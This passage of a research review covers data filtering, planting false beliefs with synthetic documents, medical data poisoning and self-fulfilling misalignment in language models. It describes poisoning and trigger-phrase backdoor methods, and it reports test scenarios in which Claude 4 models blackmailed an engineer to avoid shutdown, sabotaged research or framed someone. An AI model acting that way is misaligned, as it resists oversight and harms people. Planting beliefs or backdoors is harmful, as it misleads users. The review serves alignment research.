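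Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, faced a similar problem with 3.1 billion words of Polish print from 1800 to 1918. Searching for modern vocabulary misses some later text and wrongly flags some text from the period. "Stalin" was already a surname in the press of 1914, and a 1908 newspaper could mention 1968 as the year a loan would be paid off. Kocur removed such words from the search list and checked where doubtful scans came from. Some later text still got through, between 0.04 and 0.38% of the corpus by size. Much of it is translations, because one library filed books by the literary period of the original work.

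Kocur tested the finished models on 14 words from after 1918 and 14 from the period, each in a sentence written in period style. The largest model, with 349 million parameters, needed 3.95 bits per byte for the later words and 0.89 for the period words. A modern Polish model needed 1.26 and 1.39. The filter had used the later words to choose which documents to exclude, so Kocur repeated the test with 14 later words the filter had never used. The result was nearly the same, at 4.00 bits per byte.

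A model may give fluent but false answers about topics missing from its corpus. When Kocur prompted the Polish model about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if the union were a dynastic one. Such answers are unsurprising from a small base model that nobody trained to abstain, but they show that removing a fact and teaching a model to say "I don't know" are separate tasks.

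### Why leaked values are harder to find

Leaked attitudes may be harder to find than leaked facts, because an attitude may have no date and no particular names or words that a builder can search the corpus for. Luo and colleagues list social values from after 1913 as a kind of leakage their tests would miss, because a researcher would have to draw opinions out of the model and then judge them.

That judgement is difficult because people in the past disagreed with one another, so an opinion that sounds modern may be authentic. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the origins of Western education in India. In 1882, a colonial government commission gave the credit to the British politician Thomas Macaulay. In 1922, the Indian historian Baman Das Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way. A judge who expected everything from the period to take the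 colonial view would mistake Basu's answer for a leak.

Language models used as judges also rate the same text differently. Kocur gave five current models a written definition of prejudice and 301 passages by the Polish model, each flagged for mentioning a national, ethnic or religious group. The highest rate of prejudice reported was 6.3 times the lowest. Still, when given a prompt about Jews in Galicia, two of Kocur's models continued in the style of the period's hostile newspaper columns. This is evidence that the models picked up old attitudes, but it doesn't show that their training excluded later ones.

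### How well do vintage models represent their period?

Underwood and colleagues built a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question sets a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and calls for an answer that fits it. For open models, the researchers checked whether the authentic answer had a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. They also had models write free-form answers and graded the content mostly with Claude models. The table gives scores out of 100. The two methods use different scales, so only rows with the same method are comparable.

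| Model and method | Filling gaps in a text | Writing a passage to fit a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, probabilities | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin, probabilities | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie, free writing | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, free writing | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The comparison with the twin best isolates the effect of the training text, and talkie leads in every column. Part of this lead comes from style. In the first two columns, the answers are long enough that a model trained on the web may favor an anachronism because it is in modern English. The lead is smaller on short factual answers, where style has less room to matter.

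Talkie did much worse than GPT-6 Astra when both wrote freely. Its answers sounded about 13 years too modern on average, compared with 4 for GPT-6 Astra. But these models differ in far more than the dates of their training text. Talkie follows complicated instructions poorly, and although its corpus covers the whole century, it wasn't trained to tell one decade from another. The commercial models exaggerate the past by putting "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong and making female characters too pious.

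Underwood and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model suit different uses. A historian who wants to know how likely a statement was in 1910 needs a model whose probabilities come from the period, although no model is yet accurate enough for this. A student who wants a plausible conversation partner may do better with a model that knows what came later and can reflect on the difference.

### Removing a subject from a modern corpus

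Developers of current models usually want to remove one subject and keep everything around it. So far, the main target has been knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the usual steps. Developers first check each document against a blocklist of technical terms, because looking up words takes little compute. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the corpus. A classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples, then estimates whether each flagged document concerns the hazardous subject. Developers replace the removed documents with other text so that the model still trains on the same number of tokens.

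O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In the stricter version, they removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of midtraining documents. In the looser version, the classifier reviewed the flagged midtraining documents, and the share removed at that stage fell to about 5%. They replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

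The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of harmless biology related to the hazardous subject. Always choosing the longest of the four options on this test gives 46% correct. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that scores each option separately, so the model cannot compare them. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version and showed no clear loss on tests of unrelated knowledge.

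Filtering also produced more lasting ignorance than suppressing knowledge after pretraining, which some developers do by training the model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned suppressed models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the knowledge soon returned, but the filtered models remained ignorant. Filtered models also withstood deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times longer than suppressed ones. This is probably because suppression blocks access to knowledge that is still in the parameters, whereas a filtered model never stored it.

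At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, got a smaller effect. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with equal numbers of examples. The score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8%. Because guessing gives 25%, they count only the part above that level:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

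The filter removed about a third of the measurable knowledge, with no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. The unfiltered model knew little of the subject, so the filter had little to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also preferred to remove too much rather than too little. These differences make it hard to say which filter was better.

Removing whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject, because the documents that remain can still contain some of it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English pages that contained a few French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text,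 but training didn't reward the model for predicting them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a neutral placeholder.

Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss elsewhere. An unfiltered model would predict medical text as badly as the token-filtered model with about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train it, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

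Maini and colleagues combined filtering with rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They trained a classifier to separate safe web pages from unsafe ones and had unsafe material rewritten into safer accounts. They also added synthetic text that shows how to refuse harmful requests. Developers can instead keep the unsafe text but put a label in front of it, so that they can steer the model away from it later. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained this way still learns the hazardous knowledge.

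### What filters get wrong

A classifier can do well in testing and still fail on real text. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write hazardous and harmless ones. On these, a classifier based on the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the highest F1 score, 0.96, on a scale that balances missed documents against false alarms. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The researchers then combined the two into a two-step filter for real text, but a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the test of hazardous knowledge than one trained without a filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples.

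Developers can lower the threshold so that the classifier misses less, but then it removes more useful text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier works with a low enough threshold, provided there is enough computation for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so many documents could affect their models in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. They also point out that several large developers had reported filtering by 2025, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

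### What a model can work out or look up

Even a perfect classifier would leave clues from which a model can infer a missing fact. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No document named the city, but the models could afterward identify it as Paris. Rathi and Radford tested placeholders partly for this reason, since a model that can still read the omitted words might learn something about them from the surrounding text.

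Vintage models show the same ability in a weaker form. When prompted with a nineteenth-century Chinese term for the train that translates as "fire-wheel carriage", Liu's model generated the explanation that the name comes from the force of fire, which can be inferred from the characters alone. Talkie's corpus contains no computer code, but the model could write some very simple Python functions when given a few examples in its prompt. In its best-known success, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Its modern twin did far better on the same programming test.

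A model can infer omitted facts that follow from rules it has learned, but not arbitrary ones such as birthdays. This suggests that filtering should work less well as models get better at reasoning. Rathi and Radford instead found that their filter had a larger effect on larger models. However, their largest model was tiny by current standards, and part of the increase arose because they compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, which learn more medicine as they get larger. Nobody has yet run this experiment at a scale that would settle the question.

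Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Although their filtered models had lost the relevant knowledge, they answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An assistant with a web search tool could use information it finds online in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues see some use in this, because a company that runs its own model could connect it to a specialist database for trusted users and give everyone else only the filtered version. They also argue that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model.

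### The case for keeping some bad text

Leaving offensive text out of a model's training data may make it harder to teach the model not to be offensive. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes 1-billion-parameter models trained on different proportions of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the behaviour easier to remove afterward. With a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it generates text, models trained on some toxic text reached a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than models trained only on clean text.

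According to O'Brien and colleagues, Maini's team also found that, after safety training, filtered models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. Both teams explain this by suggesting that a model has to understand a behaviour to avoid it.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where leaving text out worked well. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the results differ because of what the filter removes. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that lacks this knowledge can't produce it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. For such tendencies, examples of what to avoid may be worth keeping. This hypothesis matters for the proposal by Chen and colleagues to filter out text about how AI systems might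 misbehave, since that text could convey both knowledge and a tendency.

Rathi and Radford's work gives some support to the hypothesis as it applies to knowledge. They trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse medical questions, and the models with token filtering learned to do so better than the unfiltered ones, even though one might expect a model that knows no medicine to have trouble recognising which questions to refuse.

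## How much added text does it take to change what a model asserts?

Adding text to a model's training data can make the model assert something that the rest of the data contradicts. AI safety researchers sometimes do this on purpose, for instance to see how a model acts in a fictional situation or to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. They usually use synthetic document training, which continues next-token prediction on machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as established fact. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Modifying LLM beliefs with synthetic document finetuning* (2025) and found that it worked for all but the most implausible claims.

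Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a version of this method on 24 false claims, including the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too much open. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't specify whether a year would still be the same length.

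A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It came up with ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already gone through post-training, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested what each copy said and did.

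### How many documents a claim needs

Models usually began to assert a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. At about 500 tokens each, that is 1 to 5 million tokens, compared with trillions in a large pretraining corpus. This comparison understates how prominent the claim is in training, because half the documents in this final stage concern that one claim. Concentrating the text this way avoids the problem with rare facts that Gu and colleagues found.

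The number of different documents matters most for implausible claims. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents, models adopted plausible claims about as well as before. For one very implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%. Variety also affects how widely a model uses a claim. Training on paraphrases of one description was enough to change the model's direct answers, but training on a wide range of documents made the model much more likely to apply the claim to related problems.

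The apparent reliability of the source made little difference. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real, respected ones had no clear effect, and neither did removing them. This may not contradict the finding by Li and colleagues that models favour formal, careful text, because their models had to choose between conflicting documents, while here all the new documents agreed. Rewriting the technical passages in everyday language did weaken the effect on some tests.

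The probability that the original model gave to a false claim was a better predictor of success. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability before training, using multiple-choice questions with the false claim as one answer. It accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests.

### How deeply the claim takes hold

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether their models used each claim when reasoning about distantly related questions, whether they kept asserting it when challenged, and whether the network represented it like ordinary knowledge. They compared training on synthetic documents with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions presenting the claim as true, and used the most effective set. For direct editing, they changed the parameters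 that link a subject to an object, so that, for example, "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F.

The tests of distant reasoning never mentioned the false claim. For the cake example, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Synthetic documents and prompting both led models to use most of the false claims, but models did this much less in practical tasks when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. Direct editing mostly failed, often because it changed one statement or consequence without connecting it to the rest of the story.

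Direct editing had looked more effective in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), which reports planting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. These results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues if editing works for single statements but not for a story made of many connected claims.

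Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep the claim when challenged. They told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also asked them to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back with details from the documents. The trained models did give up some of the least plausible claims.

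Extra reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to look for contradictions and had it generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the false and true versions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

A model may treat a claim as true in one setting and false in another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* partly replicates the work of Wang and colleagues. It argues that measurement is the main difficulty because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies, and no single test covers them all.

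Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier meant to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Their first probe, trained on general-knowledge questions, classified most of the false claims as true whether they came from documents or a prompt. Passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change, because prompted models also passed it but easily stopped asserting the claims.

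For a harder test, they planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model. They trained probes on these and 20 untouched subjects, leaving out one subject each time and testing the probe on it. The table shows how many of the false claims the probes could detect when the claims were planted with documents.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
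| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | 2 of 5 |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | All |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | All |

The result for recent events is less impressive than it looks, because no earlier training text contradicted them. The true events were also surprising, so the 70-billion-parameter model already tended to favour the false versions before the added training. Detection by the probe also doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up that style.

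In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated Qwen3-8B's internal activity into the words it was closest to producing and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In a copy trained on documents about one false claim, they found few such words when the model wrote about that claim but more when it wrote about other false claims. The training seems to have changed how the model processed the chosen claim without removing its general ability to recognise falsehoods.

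### Knowing a claim without using it

Other researchers have had less success getting models to act on what they learned. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly with OpenAI's open models. They used about 9,600 documents containing 20.5 million tokens, roughly as much text as Slocum and colleagues used, but in longer documents. Their models could often recall a claim when asked about it directly, but the claim didn't affect how they reasoned or acted in a task.

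Training was more effective when the documents were closer to the task. A model trained on the claim that European regulators prefer defensive programming may not apply it when asked to rewrite TypeScript code. It is more likely to do so if the documents mention TypeScript and the specific error checks required. But such specific documents also make the test weaker evidence that the model can apply a general claim to new situations.

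Without precautions, a model trained on thousands of documents about one claim brings it up in unrelated conversations. Efforts to prevent this cause part of the difficulty. Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in web pages and starting every synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker, and in some experiments the web pages too, so that the model would bring up the claim more often.

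*What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a similar trade-off between model sizes. A 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs to fit a false claim, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model preserved the control beliefs better but didn't always change the related ones. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models accepted planted claims at least as readily as smaller ones, across model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Today's strongest models are far more capable than any of these, so the trend may not hold for them.

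It is also unclear how long a planted claim lasts if training continues. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used the same method to teach a value, compassion for animals, and found that the method's advantage over training on example conversations disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated fine-tuning.

### Training a model to accept claims from a prompt

Synthetic document training needs a new run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model on documents about many false claims, each preceded by a tag stating its claim. They then prompted the model with a new claim in the tag. They counted the model as believing the claim only if it acted on it without mentioning the prompt as the source, either in its answer or in its written reasoning.

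On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The rise from 65% to 86% is about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of claims. Adding documents about the same claims had less effect. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate from 28% to 32%.

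The new method did almost as well as ordinary synthetic document training on questions that called for distant reasoning, but the model stuck to the claims less often when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the claim without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests. But it also trained the model on the behaviour the tests measured, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning not to mention the tag.

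### What happens when documents admit they are false

Telling a model that a training document is false does little to stop it from adopting the document's claims. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the untrue statements. Both notices weakened the effect of training for claims that contradicted basic knowledge but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could easily tell from the notice that the documents were false.

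One likely reason is that training still rewards the model for predicting the false statements under the notice. The model could learn to produce them only when the notice is present, much as source labels let a model keep conflicting answers separate. Sutradhar and Roger found that whether a model learns this kind of separation depends partly on the size of each training update. With small updates, their model accepted a training claim only when it appeared in the tag, but with updates two or four times as large, it accepted the claim even without the tag.

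Telling a model to pretend did more to stop it from asserting a false claim later than telling it that the text was false. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on example conversations, which can plant claims roughly as well as documents can, and added an instruction to act as if a false claim were true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, which have no assistant to play the role.

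### Medical misinformation in the corpus

Someone who wants to plant a false claim in a company's model usually can't control the final stage of training, but may be able to publish text that ends up in the training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated this with The Pile, a public training corpus. The researchers replaced some of its text with machine-written articles containing medical misinformation, then trained models of 1.3 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. The articles made up 0.5 or 1% of the tokens in some runs, and the researchers reduced that share in others to look for the smallest harmful amount.

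Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as finding that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation (1 million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles) increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot's *Medical misinformation AI training data poses significant risks* reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this share. The 4.8% increase is more informative than the total error rate, since small models make medical errors even without planted text. The models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles didn't cover.

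The 0.001% figure makes the attack look more efficient than it is. The planted articles competed mainly with the small part of the general corpus that concerns vaccines, where their share was much higher. The tests were also fairly easy for the planted text to influence. Alber and colleagues gave the models short openings, such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine, and reviewed the continuations by hand. This measures what a model asserts, but not whether it uses the claim in reasoning about distant topics or keeps it when challenged. The models were small and hadn't gone through post-training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants.

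Standard tests didn't reveal the change, probably because few of their questions touched on the planted claims. The corrupted models performed as well as the clean ones on public benchmarks, including medical exam questions and tests of reading and common sense. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also kept similar scores on standard medical tests after fine-tuning on false medical advice.

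Alber and colleagues had more success checking answers against a database of medical knowledge. A language model broke each passage into simple relationships, such as a drug treating a disease, and a program looked for them among 416,302 relationships drawn from the medical literature. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. But the program can confirm only what is in the database, so it may also flag correct statements about new treatments.

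It is unclear whether the amount of misinformation needed grows with the corpus. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, assuming that the effect depends on misinformation's share of the training text. But Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of documents needed to plant a narrow response to a trigger phrase stayed roughly constant as models grew.

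A model trained to give a particular response to a trigger phrase still answers as before whenever the phrase is absent, so its beliefs haven't changed. Such a response is also easier to plant than a false belief, because an unusual phrase may appear nowhere else in the corpus, leaving no other text to contradict the response. But accurate text about vaccines contradicts a false claim about them, and a larger corpus usually contains more of that text.

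### New facts and hallucination

Adding text can cause errors even if every new statement is true. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than those that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm but left most of the new facts unlearned.

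They argue that such examples teach the model to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support. This cause of hallucination differs from the missing facts that Kalai and Vempala studied, because here training on some facts makes the model less reliable about others.

More recent work on synthetic documents has found a related side effect. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and measured the probability of the answer "real". They then calculated

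separation = average P("real") for 24 real names − average P("real") for 24 fictional names

A score of 1 means the model separates real names from fictional ones perfectly, and 0 means it can't separate them at all. Some of the fictional names were famous, such as Hogwarts, while others were newly invented, such as the Ondari River. Training on documents about a single false claim made the model worse at separating real names from fictional ones. A model that treats an invented river as real is more likely to answer questions about it, although the score doesn't measure hallucination directly.

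The amount of false text can't fully explain the damage. The model trained to accept claims from a tag saw nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims, yet it kept most of its ability to recognise fictional names. Its training also included documents about true facts, as well as ordinary questions paired with the original model's answers, and the tag let it link each false claim to a particular context. Any of these differences could have helped. Neither kind of training noticeably changed scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

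## Can documents about how AI systems behave change how a model behaves?

Training text contains many claims about AI systems, from film plots about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Post-training teaches a model to answer as an AI assistant, so the model could learn from such text how an assistant is likely to behave, and then behave that way. If a model learns bad behavior this way, researchers call it self-fulfilling misalignment. A model's misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which it chooses the action its developers regard as harmful or disloyal.

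One way documents about AI systems could change a model's behavior is through the personas it learns. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. Working out who is speaking makes text easier to predict, so pretraining may teach a model to imitate many personas. On this account, post-training builds the assistant from personas the model has already learned, and documents about well-behaved AI systems would provide better personas to build from.

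### Four models with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed only in the text about AI. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. The unfiltered model got the corpus as it was. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which took out most documents about AI and nearly all negative portrayals of it. The other two models got the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses the harmful action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

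The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts on AI safety. Each of these questions had roughly 2,800 matching documents of each kind. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and these held-out questions had no matching documents. The table shows the percentage of harmful choices. For the post-trained models, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

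| Text about AI | Base model, matching questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matching questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Good examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and they worked about as well on the held-out questions. The bad examples raised the base model's rate by 6 percentage points on matching questions and made no difference on the others.

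The unfiltered base model's 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes a model prefer misbehaviour, because guessing would give 50%. The model may have barely distinguished between the options. A habit of picking the first option would also pull the rate towards 50%, since half the prompts listed the harmful option first. The unfiltered model had more of this habit than the others, though none had much, so some of its gap with the filtered model may come from the format of the test.

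All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. This narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples from 36 to 24 percentage points on matching questions. When the prompt didn't describe the assistant, the model with good examples did slightly worse than before post-training, at 13%. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking by an AI.

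Oddly, the model with bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove a behaviour more easily if the model has seen more of it early on, as in the earlier experiments with toxic text. However, this explanation doesn't easily account for what happened when the bad examples came later.

### Early or late in training

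Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. These models received about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the models given the documents throughout. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices on matching questions after post-training, with the same description of the assistant in the prompt.

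| When the documents came | Good examples, base model | Good examples, post-trained | Bad examples, base model | Bad examples, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 13.8 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Short extra stage | 0.9 | 9.4 | 73.5 | 42.6 |

Documents added late in training changed base models the most, both for better and for worse. After post-training, adding good examples only in midtraining gave about 80% of the improvement from adding them throughout training, but only about half when the prompt didn't describe the assistant. Adding bad examples late left models worse than the unfiltered model, so more bad examples don't always help post-training. Each condition had only one training run, and Tice and colleagues can't clearly explain several of these patterns.

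Training on the good examples also reduced general ability somewhat. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. The largest drops were in simple science questions, from 85% to 74%, and physical common sense, from 66% to 55%. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of this is due to chance.

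Minder's team found stronger evidence for starting early. They had a language model write first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in light of a constitution, a written statement of the values the assistant should have. The reflections average 53 tokens and added only about 0.5% to the corpus. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another only near the end. Both were scored on the same tokens overall.

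The model that started early followed the constitution better and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. The late reflections didn't improve those choices, but they did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The early model's advantage in the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, and about 19 in the larger one. The advantage shrank when the example conversations used in post-training didn't express the same persona as the reflections.

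This conflicts with the finding that late documents capture most of the benefit. The most likely reason is that the two studies taught different things. A model may be able to learn late from documents about an AI refusing to deceive its developers, because they closely resemble a test question about deceiving developers. General values that carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas may take longer to learn. But this explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their documents, post-training and tests, and Minder and colleagues used even smaller models.

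### Showing the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has applied similar methods to its commercial models. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mostly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. A scenario in which an AI uses tools and discovers a threat to itself looks more like the opening of a thriller than a chat, and the models seem to have done what their pretraining text suggested an AI would do next. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

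To reduce misalignment, the team generated tens of thousands of scenarios like the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the AI behaved well. The average misalignment rate on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated new answers with extra instructions to think about ethics, act openly and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training. The AI still behaved well in every transcript, but it was more likely to discuss its values and reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly 85 million tokens. They conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The extra instructions could have changed other things about the answers, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving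 reasons.

The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice. These looked much less like the test, since the AI itself has nothing to gain or lose. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, whereas training on the test-like scenarios had improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour on held-out parts of the audit. Most of the benefit depended on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered more than the subject of the conversations.

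Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves admirably, then on a small set of ordinary example conversations. A large, well-made set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the blackmail test. Many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation and narrated its thoughts and feelings. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

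Tice and colleagues had gotten poor results from stories when they added a loyal AI companion to classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*. They suspected that too many of the tokens in long fiction go to plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply the stories' lessons to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's stories concentrated on how the AI makes decisions, and its models were more capable, so either explanation could account for the difference in results. Anthropic's team is unsure which features of its stories matter.

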